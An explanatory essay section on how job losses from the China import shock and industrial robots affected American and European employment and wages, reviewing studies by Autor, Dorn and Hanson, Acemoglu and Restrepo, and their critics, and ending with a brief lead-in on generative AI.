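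New work can also come from sources other than technology. During World War II, the American government paid for large factories in particular counties. By 1950, the share of workers in new kinds of jobs was 0.35 percentage points higher there than in similar counties, up from no difference in 1940. MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* quotes Autor's conclusion that "wherever we make new investments, we end up getting new specializations". Ageing had a similar effect on personal services, where new job titles multiplied with few patents involved. This complicates the idea of a race between two kinds of technology, since a country could fall behind just because people stopped buying what its workers made. Autor and colleagues found signs of this in the occupations most exposed to Chinese imports, where new job titles appeared more slowly.

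## What did the China shock reveal about adjustment?

Some of the best-studied job losses of recent decades came from imports rather than machines. The China shock is the rapid growth of Chinese manufactured exports, from the 1990s to about 2010, and its effects on workers in importing countries. A cheap imported chair affects an American furniture worker much as a chair made by a new machine would. Buyers save money, and the people who used to make chairs need other work. Trade statistics show when the imports arrived and which industries they competed with, so economists could trace the consequences in unusual detail.

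### The consensus of the 1990s

A famous 1941 paper on trade theory showed that trading with a country where labour is plentiful can lower wages even while national income grows. So when American pay became more unequal in the 1980s, economists asked whether imports from poorer countries were the cause. Krugman (2019) recalls in *What Economists (Including Me) Got Wrong About Globalization* that they estimated what wages would have been without manufactured imports from developing countries. Those imports were worth only about 2 percent of rich countries' GDP, which was too little to change relative wages much.

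By 2000, according to VoxEU's *The 1990s trade and wages debate in retrospect*, most economists blamed skill-biased technological change rather than trade. They did so more because they doubted the trade explanation than because they had direct evidence about technology.

Economists also expected any losses from trade to spread thinly. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, illustrate the reasoning with furniture factories in North Carolina. If workers move easily between industries and regions, those laid off when a factory closes take other jobs until pay for similar workers has fallen slightly everywhere. The closure then hurts them no more than it hurts equally skilled service workers in Houston or Miami. On this view, economists only needed to study broad classes of workers, such as people who hadn't gone to college.

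Krugman, who won a Nobel Prize for his research on trade, helped form this consensus. He thinks it was probably right about the early 1990s but missed what came next. Developing countries' manufactured exports have roughly tripled as a share of the world economy since then, and the American trade deficit surged. He estimates that the deficit explains more than half of the roughly 20 percent fall in American manufacturing employment between 1997 and 2005. The models behind the consensus gave deficits no role. Krugman also calls it "a major mistake" that he and others rarely studied workers in particular industries and communities. As a partial excuse, he says nobody in the mid-1990s could have known how fast trade or the deficit would grow.

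Economists had a better excuse for missing the size of the shock than for expecting workers to adjust easily. Krugman (2008) had warned that the data behind the consensus were increasingly out of date. By 2000, economists had already found that people who lost jobs in mass layoffs tended to earn permanently less than similar workers, and that less-educated workers seldom left places in a slump. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) cites both findings as clues to the disruption that followed.

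### Measuring the shock place by place

National figures can't isolate the effect of imports, because many other things change at the same time. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) instead compared places more and less exposed to Chinese imports, which economists call a local labour market study. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties that many people commute between but few commute out of.

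Next, they estimated how much new Chinese competition each zone faced. They shared out the growth in imports of each industry's goods according to where that industry's American workers were:

exposure of zone i = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ ÷ Lⱼ) × (ΔMⱼ ÷ Lᵢ)

Here Lᵢⱼ is the number of workers in zone i in industry j, Lⱼ is the number in that industry nationally, ΔMⱼ is the growth in American imports of that industry's goods from China, and Lᵢ is the total number of workers in the zone. The sum covers 397 manufacturing industries.

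Suppose imports of Chinese furniture grow by $5 billion. A small zone with 4 percent of the country's furniture workers gets 4 percent of that growth, or $200 million. If the zone has 50,000 workers in all, its exposure is $4,000 per worker. A city with as many furniture workers but 500,000 workers in all would have an exposure of only $400 per worker. From 2000 to 2007, actual exposure rose by about $3,490 per worker around Providence, Rhode Island, an old manufacturing centre, and by $490 around New Orleans.

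Comparing exposure directly with job losses would mislead, because imports also rise with American demand. If Americans buy more computers, imports from China grow, but American computer factories may hire too, which hides the harm from competition. Autor, Dorn and Hanson wanted to measure only the import growth caused by changes inside China, such as market reforms and rising productivity. They used an instrument, a variable that predicts exposure but should not affect local jobs in any other way. Theirs was the growth of Chinese exports of the same goods to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If sales of Chinese chairs are rising quickly in all these countries at once, the likely cause is in China rather than in American tastes.

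With the instrument, $1,000 of extra exposure per worker over a decade lowered the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by an estimated 0.60 percentage points, compared with 0.17 without it.

The instrument would fail if something else hurt the same industries in every rich country. For example, a new machine that ruined labour-intensive factories everywhere could cause both the job losses and the imports. Autor and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but they looked for signs of it in earlier decades. Zones that later faced the most Chinese competition had not been losing manufacturing jobs unusually fast in the 1970s and 1980s, so whatever hurt them began at about the same time as the imports.

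### What happened in the exposed places

The table shows the effects of $1,000 of extra exposure per worker over a decade. Between 2000 and 2007, that was roughly the gap in exposure between zones at the 75th and 25th percentiles.

| Outcome | Effect of $1,000 more exposure |
|---|---|
| Share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs | −0.60 points |
| Share in other jobs | −0.18 points (not clearly different from zero) |
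| Share unemployed | +0.22 points |
| Share neither working nor looking for work | +0.55 points |
| Weekly pay in manufacturing | No clear change |
| Weekly pay in other sectors | −0.8% |
| Government benefits per resident | +$58 a year |
| Household wage income per working-age adult | −$549 a year |

Other jobs in the affected areas did not grow as factory jobs disappeared, which they would have done if compensation mechanisms had worked locally. Nearly three-quarters of the people who stopped working also stopped looking for work, so most of the fall in employment did not show up in unemployment figures. Any movement of people out of these areas was too small to detect. The employment rate fell by 1.11 points among people who had not gone to college and by 0.42 points among those who had.

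Wicksell had expected displaced workers to find jobs by accepting less pay. Pay outside manufacturing did fall, probably because laid-off factory workers competed for those jobs while residents had less money to spend locally. But the lower pay did not lead to more jobs outside manufacturing. Pay in manufacturing may have held up only because the most productive workers kept their jobs.

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main federal programme for people who lose work to imports, paid out only an extra 23 cents per resident, while disability benefits rose by about $8 per resident. Roughly one in ten of the people who lost employment went on to disability benefits, which most recipients keep until they retire or die.

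Autor, Dorn and Hanson used these results to estimate the national effect. Imports from China grew by $1,140 per worker in the 1990s and by another $1,839 between 2000 and 2007. At 0.6 percentage points per $1,000, that growth would have lowered the share of working-age people in manufacturing by 1.78 points, or 44 percent of the actual fall. But some of the imports came because Americans wanted more goods, and those imports probably eliminated fewer jobs. They attributed only 48 percent of the variation in import growth to Chinese supply, which lowered their estimate of China's share of the fall to 21 percent, or about 1.5 million jobs. In their summary they wrote "one-quarter", which is closer to the 26 percent they calculated for 2000–2007 alone.

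### Ten and twenty years later

In a 2016 review of the research, Autor, Dorn and Hanson concluded that wages and labor force participation in the exposed places stayed low for at least a decade after the shock began. Economists could still hope that these places were just slow to adjust. By 2021, Autor, Dorn and Hanson could study what happened after the shock had stopped growing. China's manufacturing exports grew about 8 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's from 2001 to 2010, but slightly slower from 2010 to 2018.

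The harm from Chinese imports outlasted their growth. Autor and colleagues found that the zones exposed to them still had less manufacturing work, lower employment rates and lower incomes in 2019. The fall in the overall employment rate accounted for about 86 percent of the loss in manufacturing employment. Net out-migration was modest and occurred only among immigrants and among native-born people aged 25 to 39. The damage was worse in zones that had few college graduates or depended on a narrow range of industries.

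These results describe places rather than the people who lost their jobs. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues used payroll records from 43 states to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. The table applies their estimates to a hypothetical zone with 1,000 working-age adults, 750 of whom were working in 2000. The zone's exposure is one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) above average, and each figure is the difference from a similar zone with average exposure.

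| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −8 | −14 |
| Other jobs | +5 | +35 |
| All jobs | −3 | +21 |
| Employment rate | −1.4 points | About −1 point |

By 2019 the zone has 21 more jobs than its twin but a lower employment rate, because its population has grown more. If its 771 jobs amount to 74 percent of working-age adults, it must have about 1,042 such adults. That fits the separate estimate that exposure raised the working-age population by 3 to 5 percent, almost entirely after 2010. The job-count claim therefore holds for these places, but their employment rate had not recovered 19 years after the shock began.

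New people filled most of the new jobs, and many of them were still children in 2000. More than 95 percent of the net gain in jobs went to college graduates, and most of it went to women. American-born Hispanic workers and immigrants did much better than white and Black workers without degrees. The jobs were mainly in health care, schools, shops and restaurants, most of which pay less than manufacturing does for similar workers.

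By 2010, the employment rate of people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 had fallen by almost 1 percentage point in zones exposed to Chinese imports, relative to manufacturing workers elsewhere. Most of that gap had closed by 2019, but many workers had moved into lower-paying industries, and fewer had reached well-paid jobs. Middle earners who stayed in manufacturing in the same zone were also less likely to move up the pay scale. Workers who had started on low pay lost the most, while the best-paid nearly caught up with their counterparts elsewhere.

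Exposed workers also became less likely to take a job in another zone, contrary to what most economists expected. Autor and colleagues don't establish why, but migration did not bring about the adjustment that the 1990s models had predicted.

In 2013, Autor, Dorn and Hanson expected the losses to fade as the affected workers retired or died, while the gains from trade continued. Cities that lost telephone operator jobs had recovered that way, as school-leavers took up typing instead. New generations also found work in the places hit by Chinese imports, but by 2019 this had not restored the employment rate.

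### Do local losses add up to a national loss?

The step from zones to the whole country is the weakest part of the 2013 study. *You Autor Know* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, explains that comparing places leaves out any effect that a shock had on all of them equally. The comparison of places in the telephone operator research had the same problem.

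Suppose one zone has an exposure of $3,000 per worker and another has $1,000, and the share of people in manufacturing changes by 1.2 points less favourably in the first. At least three national stories fit that gap:

| Effect of imports on manufacturing's share of jobs | Zone with $3,000 | Zone with $1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition only | −1.8 points | −0.6 points | 1.2 |
| Competition, plus a gain of 1.2 points everywhere | −0.6 points | +0.6 points | 1.2 |
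| Competition, plus a gain of 2 points everywhere | +0.2 points | +1.4 points | 1.2 |

A gain everywhere is plausible because cheap Chinese parts lower American firms' costs, and cheap consumer goods leave households with more to spend on other things. The missing effect could also be negative, since people who lose their jobs in Providence buy less from the rest of the country. Autor, Dorn and Hanson based the national totals in their 2013 study on the assumption in the first row. They stated this assumption and thought it realistic because trade was so unbalanced. In 2007 Americans bought $330 billion of goods from China and sold it $57 billion.

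People should therefore treat the widely quoted totals with caution. MIT's *Q&A*, an interview with Autor, puts the losses by 2011 at 1 million manufacturing jobs and 2.4 million jobs overall. AEI cites a similar total, 2.35 million, but describes it as manufacturing jobs alone. Both figures are national estimates extrapolated from comparisons between areas or industries.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson tried to account for cheaper inputs and exports, at least when comparing zones. Leaving out the Chinese goods that American firms use as inputs reduced the effect on manufacturing from 0.60 points to 0.49, and subtracting American exports to China reduced it to 0.45. Others have found larger offsets. AEI cites Feenstra, Ma and Xu (2019), whose imprecise estimates suggest that jobs gained from exports to China may have largely offset those lost to imports. It also cites Wang and colleagues (2018),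 who found that cheaper inputs raised total employment in exposed zones even as manufacturing shrank. *Places versus people* partly supports them on the number of jobs but not on the employment rate.

Other countries' experience suggests that these offsets are real but vary with what a country bought and sold. Autor and colleagues report that job losses were smaller in Germany and Switzerland, which sold much more to China as it grew, than in the United States and Britain. Japanese areas whose industries faced large growth in Chinese imports gained jobs, because firms there bought many Chinese parts and exported more. Another study found sizeable job gains from Chinese parts in Germany, but none in the United States, Britain or France.

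### How large was the effect?

Economists also dispute the size of the gap between zones. AEI lists several studies that changed one part of the method and found a much smaller effect on manufacturing:

- Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2022) refined the statistical method, and the effect fell by 55 percent.
- Bloom and colleagues (2024) used only 1997 to 2007, between two years in which the government surveyed businesses most thoroughly. The effect fell by 58 percent.
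- Jakubik and Stolzenburg (2020) counted only the value that China itself added to its exports. A phone assembled in China can contain American parts, which the original method counted as Chinese competition. The gap in job losses between typical zones was 55 percent smaller than in the 2013 study.

Two of the three estimates in de Chaisemartin and Lei (2023) showed exposed zones gaining manufacturing jobs, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish much. If the true effect is about half the original one, China accounts for about 10 percent of the manufacturing decline, instead of the 21 percent that Autor, Dorn and Hanson attributed to it.

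Borusyak and colleagues worked out what the instrument requires rather than rejecting it. Chinese export growth in an industry must be unrelated to whatever else was hurting that industry in the United States. A good test is whether the shock "predicts" earlier job losses, which it should not. According to Autor and colleagues, both teams ran such tests, and the instrument passed nearly all of them.

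The usual margins of error can also be too narrow because they are calculated as if distant zones were independent. Two furniture towns a thousand miles apart face the same Chinese imports and the same changes in the furniture trade, so the 722 zones provide fewer than 722 independent pieces of evidence. Adão, Kolesár and Morales published a correction in 2019 that can make the margins considerably wider.

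Commenting on the 2021 study, Bertrand (2021) questioned how much of the national decline in manufacturing the China shock explains, but said this doesn't weaken the evidence that extreme exposure left some communities worse off for a long time. That evidence matters most for the claim about displaced workers, and it would hold even if the national total were far smaller than 1.5 million jobs.

Other economists have tried to estimate the missing national effect with general-equilibrium models. These describe the whole economy, including prices, trade between regions and workers' moves between jobs, and calculate how it would have developed without China's growth. Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro published the best-known one in 2019. They estimated that the China shock eliminated about 550,000 US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, compared with 982,000 in the 2013 study, but that the country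 as a whole gained.

Autor and colleagues accept that the national gains were positive but small, and they don't think their results justify tariffs. Krugman agrees, arguing that the speed of the change did the damage and that undoing it now would be another sudden change. But Autor and colleagues also found regional income differences four times as large as standard models predict. Even when they used high estimates of what consumers saved on Chinese goods, a substantial number of zones were poorer on average than they would have been without the China shock. Models that assume people move easily understate such losses, and payroll records show that people moved less than expected.

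### Is a trade shock evidence about technology?

Imports and machines can both take a person's work, but they may not affect employment in the same way. Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared their effects in *Untangling Trade and Technology* (2015). They measured each zone's exposure to computers by the share of its workers in routine occupations, because zones with more of this work had adopted computers faster. To avoid picking up the effects of recent events, they predicted this share from the industries each zone had in 1950.

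The two kinds of exposure were almost uncorrelated, which made it much easier to tell their effects apart. Chinese imports mainly hurt places that made furniture, toys, clothes and shoes, many of them in southern states such as Tennessee and North Carolina. Routine work was common around the Great Lakes and in the offices of New York, Chicago and Los Angeles.

The table uses their estimates for 1990–2007 to compare a zone at the 75th percentile of each exposure ranking with one at the 25th. It shows the difference, per decade, in the percentage of working-age people in each kind of job.

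| | More exposed to computers | More exposed to Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Routine jobs (production, clerical, sales) | −1.3 | −0.5 |
| Managers, professionals and technicians | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Manual jobs (repair, farming, services) | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| All jobs | −0.8 | −0.9 |

Autor, Dorn and Hanson concluded that imports reduced employment, while computers changed the mix of jobs without a net fall. The bottom row supports this less strongly than their conclusion suggests, because the two estimated falls are almost the same size. The estimate for imports is more precise and is clearly different from zero. The range for computers runs from a fall of about 2.6 points to a rise of about 1 point, so the data are consistent with no effect but also with a bigger fall than imports caused. When Autor, Dorn and Hanson left imports out of the calculation, the estimated fall from computers was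 only 0.2 points.

Women's employment fell by about 1.8 percentage points per decade in places with more routine work. Fewer men held routine jobs too, but other men moved into professional and managerial work, which offset the decline. Women had no such gain. The finding that computers were neutral for employment is therefore an average across men and women that obscures the loss among women.

The evidence on the mix of jobs is firmer. Computers reduced employment only in routine work, as the task model predicts. Imports reduced it in all types of work, and only about half of the manufacturing jobs they eliminated were on the production line. The rest mostly belonged to managers, professionals, technicians and office staff. A firm that computerises its accounts needs fewer clerks, but lower costs may help it grow. If a factory can't compete with imports, it may close, and then its accountants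 and engineers lose their jobs too.

Machines and imports also differ in where the money goes. When an American firm installs a better machine, its customers' savings and its extra profit mostly stay in the country, where people can spend them on other American work. When Americans buy a Chinese chair instead, they still save money, but the rest of the price goes to firms and workers in China, who bought far less from the United States than they sold to it. Krugman doubts that a trade deficit reduces total demand for labour in the long run, but he accepts that a sudden one makes adjustment harder. This gives some reason to expect new machinery to do less damage to total employment than an equally large increase in imports.

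Trade may not always have been a separate cause of job losses. AEI points out that if Chinese imports had not grown, firms might have automated faster to keep their costs down, or bought from Vietnam instead, and some of the same workers would have lost their jobs anyway. That matters a great deal for judging tariffs but less for judging how people adjust, because the workers had to find new jobs whatever the cause.

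Regions also seem to adjust slowly to shocks other than trade. Autor and colleagues compared the China shock with the decline of American coal mining after 1980 and with the recession of 2007–2009. Coal regions still had lower employment rates more than 25 years after the decline began, and the areas the recession hit hardest still had lower rates ten years after it ended. The China shock did more damage than either, but the pattern was similar. In all three cases, many jobs disappeared from particular places fairly quickly, which mostly didn't happen with computers. A technology that closed whole workplaces in a few regions would probably have effects like those of the China shock. Economists could test this with the same method by studying industrial robots, which firms installed mainly in manufacturing areas.

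## Did industrial robots reduce employment?

Industrial robots provide a more direct test of technology's effect on employment than Chinese imports do, because firms buy robots to do work that people did before. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counts a machine as an industrial robot if it works without an operator and its owner can reprogram it for different tasks, such as welding, painting or packing. This definition excludes looms and lifts. The federation surveys robot suppliers every year, and most studies of whole industries and regions rely on its counts.

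### Robots in American commuting zones

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) applied the method of the China studies to the same 722 commuting zones. Nobody records how many robots each zone has, so they predicted the number from the zone's mix of industries:

exposure of zone c = Σᵢ (share of zone c's workers in industry i) × (robots added per thousand workers in industry i)

"Robots and Jobs" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) measures a place's exposure to robots by multiplying each industry's share of local employment by the robots that industry added per thousand workers, then summing across industries. It first subtracts the robots an industry would have added just to keep pace with its own output. Suppose that, after this subtraction, carmakers added 20 robots per thousand workers and food manufacturers added 5. A town with 10 percent of its workers in car plants and 20 percent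 in food factories has an exposure of 0.10 × 20 + 0.20 × 5 = 3 robots per thousand workers. Between 1993 and 2007, the United States added about one robot per thousand workers. Exposure was less than 0.7 in many places, but 5 to 10 in parts of the Rust Belt and Texas.

A struggling firm may buy robots to cut costs, so its troubles could explain both the robots and the layoffs. To avoid this problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo used data from other rich countries as an instrument, as the China studies had. They counted the robots the same industries had added in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in adopting them.

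Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered a US commuting zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77 percent, compared with a zone that had no exposure to robots. Blue-collar workers such as machinists, welders and assemblers lost the most jobs, and no type of occupation clearly gained any.

Several checks support these estimates. The most exposed zones did no worse than others between 1970 and 1990. Within manufacturing, the industries that bought the most robots tended to face less new competition from China, which helps separate the effects of robots from those of Chinese imports. Carmakers owned 38 percent of the robots, but the results don't depend on the car industry or on Detroit.

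Only about a third of the lost jobs were in manufacturing. The rest were mostly in construction, shops and personal services, whose customers had less to spend. This knock-on effect, nearly two other jobs lost for each manufacturing job, is surprisingly large compared with the 0.3 or so in the 2013 study of Chinese imports. The ratios don't have to match, but the difference suggests that the estimate of local job losses is less certain than its margin of error implies.

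### From commuting zones to the whole country

As with Chinese imports, comparing areas misses any gains they all share, such as cheaper cars. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore estimated these gains with a model of trade between zones.

| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Exposed zones relative to others | Whole country, after shared gains |
|---|---|---|
| Employment rate | −0.39 points | −0.20 points |
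| Hourly wages | −0.77% | −0.42% |
| Jobs lost per robot | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Jobs lost to the 120,000 robots added, 1993–2007 | 756,000 | 400,000 |

The second column depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data on zones. The model assumes that a robot does the work of three people and cuts the cost of the tasks it takes over by 30 percent. It also assumes that buyers switch readily between goods from different areas and that wages adjust until supply and demand for labour balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo tried other values for several of these numbers, and the results changed little. But the shared gains offset 0.19 of the 0.39 points, so if they were about twice as large as the model implies, the national loss would disappear.

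The estimates also depend on the period studied. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the data to 2014, the local effect on the employment rate shrank to 0.25 points per robot, while the effect on wages grew to 1.13 percent. They suggest that some of the lost employment may have come back as wages continued to adjust. That would be Wicksell's mechanism, in which people get jobs by accepting less pay. They estimate the national loss over this longer period at about 420,000 jobs and 1 percent of hourly wages.

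### The objection that the national loss is small and unproven

The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that focuses on low- and middle-income workers, responded sharply to an earlier version of the study. In *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, Mishel and Bivens (2017) praised the local estimates but rejected using them to calculate a national total.

Mishel and Bivens argued first that the estimated job losses were small, even if correct. In their 2017 working paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo had estimated that robots lowered the employment rate by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points, or 360,000 to 670,000 jobs. The upper figure is about 40,000 jobs a year, roughly 2 percent of the country's annual net job growth at the time. The employment rate of Americans aged 25 to 54 fell by 4.1 points between 2000 and 2016, about twelve times the larger robot effect. Mishel and Bivens also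 calculated that Chinese imports eliminated four times as many jobs per year as robots did between 1999 and 2007.

Their argument about timing is weaker. They wrote that robot use grew as fast in the 1990s, when the employment rate rose, as in the 2000s, when it fell. But in the published study, the number of robots per thousand workers rises from about 0.4 in the early 1990s to 0.7 in 2000 and 1.4 in the late 2000s, so growth was faster in the second decade. The effect of robots is still far too small to explain the fall in the employment rate.

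Mishel and Bivens's best objection is to the assumption that wages balance the supply of and demand for labor. Under that assumption, everyone who looks for work finds it, yet Acemoglu and Restrepo's own results showed higher unemployment in exposed zones. If the economy was short of spending in 1990 or 2007, the model's estimates of the robot effect could include the effects of weak demand. Mishel and Bivens admit that a more realistic model could also make the robot effect worse, because total spending falls if robots move income from workers to owners, who save more of it.

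The published version addresses some of these criticisms. It advises more caution about the national figures than the local ones, and it describes job losses to date as limited, but it still relies on a model in which the labour market clears.

Mishel and Bivens also pointed out that investment in computers and other equipment had neutral or positive effects in the same zones. Since firms spend far more on such equipment than on robots, they concluded that automation as a whole had probably been good for working-class Americans. But Acemoglu and Restrepo think most of this equipment shouldn't count as automation, because it makes workers more productive without taking over their tasks. Either way, the harm they found comes from robots, and extending that finding to technology in general would be a mistake.

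### Other countries

In *Robots at Work* (2018), Graetz and Michaels compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth and lowered the prices of the industries' products. They found no significant fall in total employment. But according to their summary for IZA, also titled *Robots at work*, low-skilled workers lost hours and pay, and middle-skilled workers lost somewhat less. Comparing industries also leaves out job losses at local shops and builders, which account for most of the American losses.

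Germany is a better comparison because economists there used the American method. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) studied 402 local labour markets between 1994 and 2014. Germany had far more robots than the United States. The average area's exposure rose by 4.6 robots per thousand workers, and some branches of the car industry added more than 100 per thousand.

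| | United States, 1990–2007 | Germany, 1994–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in total employment per extra robot per thousand workers | About −1% | +0.07% |
| Approximate margin of error | −1.5% to −0.5% | −0.3% to +0.4% |
| Jobs in manufacturing | Fell | Fell, by about half as much per robot |
| Jobs in services | Fell | Rose enough to offset the loss |

The two ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. In Germany the new jobs were mainly in services that local businesses buy, so some compensation mechanism did work there.

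German manufacturers mostly kept their existing workers and moved them to new tasks, often better-paid ones. But they hired fewer young people, who started their careers in services instead, and more young people chose university over vocational training. English bootmaking had adjusted in the same way. Most men already in the trade stayed, and fewer young men joined.

Average earnings among German manufacturing workers hardly changed. Workers whose plants kept them earned more, but those who had to leave their plant or industry suffered significant losses and did not easily recover. The claim about displaced workers therefore fails even in Germany, where total employment held up.

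Nobody has established why Germany did better. Dauth and colleagues found that manufacturing losses were concentrated in areas with weaker unions, which suggests that unions helped. Germany also makes many of the world's robots. By Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures, it exports more than six times as much robot-related equipment per worker as the United States, so some of the work of building the machines was done in Germany. Say's old argument that building machines creates work can hold for an exporting country even if it fails for the world as a whole.

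### Why firms that buy robots hire more people

Studies of individual firms seem to contradict the American results. In *Robots and Firms*, Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Within four years of adopting robots, firms produced 20 to 25 percent more and employed about 10 percent more people, while labour's share of their costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. In a paper on the Netherlands, Acemoglu et al. (2025) note that most firm-level studies, including ones from France, Canada, Denmark and the United States, also find that firms expand after adopting robots.

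One reason is that successful firms are more likely to buy robots. The Spanish adopters were already larger and more productive. Koch and colleagues allowed for this by comparing adopters with otherwise similar firms. But a firm that has just won a big order may buy robots and hire people to fill it, and the order won't appear in the firm's past records.

The other reason is competition. Robots lower a firm's costs, which lets it take customers from firms without them. Suppose an industry has two firms with 100 workers each, and every worker makes 10 chairs a day. Firm A buys robots, increases its output by 25 percent and hires 10 more people, roughly as the Spanish firms did.

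| | Before | After, if total sales don't change | After, if total sales rise 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs sold by A | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Chairs sold by B | 1,000 | 750 | 900 |
| Workers at A | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Workers at B | 100 | 75 | 90 |
| Workers in the industry | 200 | 185 | 200 |

In the middle column, the industry has lost 15 of its 200 jobs. An economist who compared the two firms would see that A had grown while B had shrunk, and might wrongly conclude that robots create jobs. The industry keeps all 200 jobs only if cheaper chairs attract enough new buyers, which depends on the price elasticity of demand, as in the cloth trade Bessen studied.

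VoxEU's *Robots and firms*, a summary of the Spanish study, reports significant job losses at competing firms that did not adopt robots, as robot users took a larger share of sales. *Robots and Work*, a study of American manufacturing plants from 2010 to 2022, finds that employment rose by about 15 percent at plants that adopted robots and fell at plants that didn't. The net effect on employment across whole industries was negligible.

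Area studies count B's layoffs as well as A's hiring, because a zone's exposure depends on how many people work in industries that use robots, whether or not their own employer has any. They also include any jobs lost at shops where B's former workers no longer spend money. That makes them the better guide to total employment, though they estimate the effect on one place relative to others.

The negligible effect in American industries after 2010 is still hard to reconcile with the job losses that Acemoglu and Restrepo found for 1993–2007. Later robots may have reduced employment less, or matching plants by industry and local labour market may miss differences between industries that comparing commuting zones captures.

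### The average effect across studies

Several research teams have statistically combined these results in meta-analyses. In *Robots vs. workers. Evidence from a meta-analysis*, Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2025) collected 644 estimates of the effect on employment from 33 studies, and 195 estimates of the effect on wages from 19 of them. The average effect on both was minimal. Results were worse for the United States, for manufacturing and for middle-skilled occupations.

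Two other reviews are about wages. In *Robots and wages*, Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2025) gathered 2,468 estimates from 55 papers and found an average effect close to zero. In Asia Times, members of a team led by the University of Canterbury in New Zealand describe a similar result from 52 studies and 2,586 estimates. The three reviews cover many of the same studies, so they aren't independent confirmations.

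Large effects in opposite directions can produce an average near zero. If half of the estimates came from firms like A and half from firms like B, they could cancel out even if the industry had shrunk. Jurkat and colleagues looked for such differences in wages and found no economically significant effect in any group of countries or workers, or at the level of firms, industries or regions. The average wage effect is therefore probably not the result of large opposite effects. But their review did not cover employment, so the average effect on jobs could still combine gains and losses that cancel out.

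The reviews also cast some doubt on the American results. Guarascio and colleagues found that studies reporting wage losses were more likely to be published. Jurkat and colleagues found little sign of this in general, but they did find it in research on the United States. If journals or researchers favour striking losses, the published American estimates will be too large on average, even if each team worked honestly. This is a reason to give some weight to the smaller estimates from elsewhere, though it doesn't show that Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate, which has been checked more than most, is too large.

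### Automation and American wage inequality

Robots lowered pay mostly for low earners. In areas exposed to robots, Acemoglu and Restrepo found clear wage losses only below about the 35th percentile of pay. Among workers without a college degree, the losses extended up to the 85th percentile. Even workers with master's degrees and doctorates did not gain.

In a 2022 article, Acemoglu and Restrepo looked beyond robots to automation in general, including software and specialised machinery. They attributed between 50 and 70 percent of the changes in the American wage structure since about 1980 to automation. They reasoned that when an industry automates quickly, the groups of workers who did much of its routine work lose tasks, so their pay should fall relative to other groups. In later work with 500 groups, they added new tasks to the calculation and explained an even larger share of the changes.

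These percentages describe differences between the average wages of groups, not inequality among people of the same education, age, sex and origin, which accounted for much of the growth in inequality. Mishel and Bivens stress that wages diverged mostly within occupations, and that the top 1 percent doubled its share of income between 1979 and 2007 because of finance and executive pay. An explanation of group averages can be correct without explaining these changes. In the German study, for example, robots made little difference to the gap between graduates and non-graduates but opened a large one between similar factory workers who kept their place and those who lost it.

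Critics also dispute the link between demand for tasks and pay. Between 1999 and 2016, employment grew mainly in the lowest-paid occupations, yet wages at the 20th and 30th percentiles rose by only about 2 percent, compared with 17 percent at the 90th percentile. Mishel and Bivens argue that if demand for tasks set wages, low-paid workers would have done better. But displaced factory and office workers also moved into those occupations, which could have held pay down even if demand for the work rose.

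In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) blame employers' power over pay rather than technology, emphasising the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage. Acemoglu and Restrepo had tested part of this explanation and found that allowing for falling union membership barely changed their results.

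The two explanations are hard to separate, however. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention that union pressure for higher wages could lead American carmakers to install robots, while Mishel and Bivens suggest that robots may weaken unions by eliminating unionised jobs. If so, both explanations account for some of the same fall in pay. It is reasonable to say that automation contributed a lot to the widening wage gaps between groups, but much less safe to say that it caused 50 to 70 percent of American wage inequality.

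### How much the robot evidence weakens each claim

A loss of 400,000 jobs to industrial robots over seventeen years barely weakens the claim that technology creates more jobs than it destroys. It averages about 24,000 jobs a year, and the country was adding far more than that.

The evidence weakens the long-run employment claim a little. The best estimate is that robots lowered the US employment rate by about 0.2 percentage points between 1990 and 2007, though an effect of zero remains possible. In Germany, which had many more robots, the effect was close to zero. But the United States had few robots, and if each additional robot had the same effect, five more per thousand workers would lower the employment rate by a full point, about as much as the estimated local effect of Chinese imports. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that the effect per robot might change as robots spread, because new tasks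 could take time to appear.

The claim that displaced workers find comparable work is harder to defend. German workers who had to leave their plants lost earnings, even though the number of jobs around them was growing.

The wage claim is weakest in the United States. If the estimates up to 2014 are right, robots lowered average hourly pay there by about 1 percent, and by more for people without degrees, while employment partly recovered. The average effect on pay across countries is close to zero, so the American studies are good reason to worry about wages in the United States, but not to assume that robots lower pay everywhere.

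## Does artificial intelligence fit the old pattern?

Industrial robots took over tasks such as welding and packing, but not most office work. Generative AI, software that writes text or computer code on request, can do many of the tasks that people moved into after earlier machines arrived. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made the technology popular, in November 2022, so economists have about four years of data. They can look for early job losses, but they can't measure the long-run effect while the economy is still adjusting, so they have to argue about whether the conditions that let employment recover in the past still hold.

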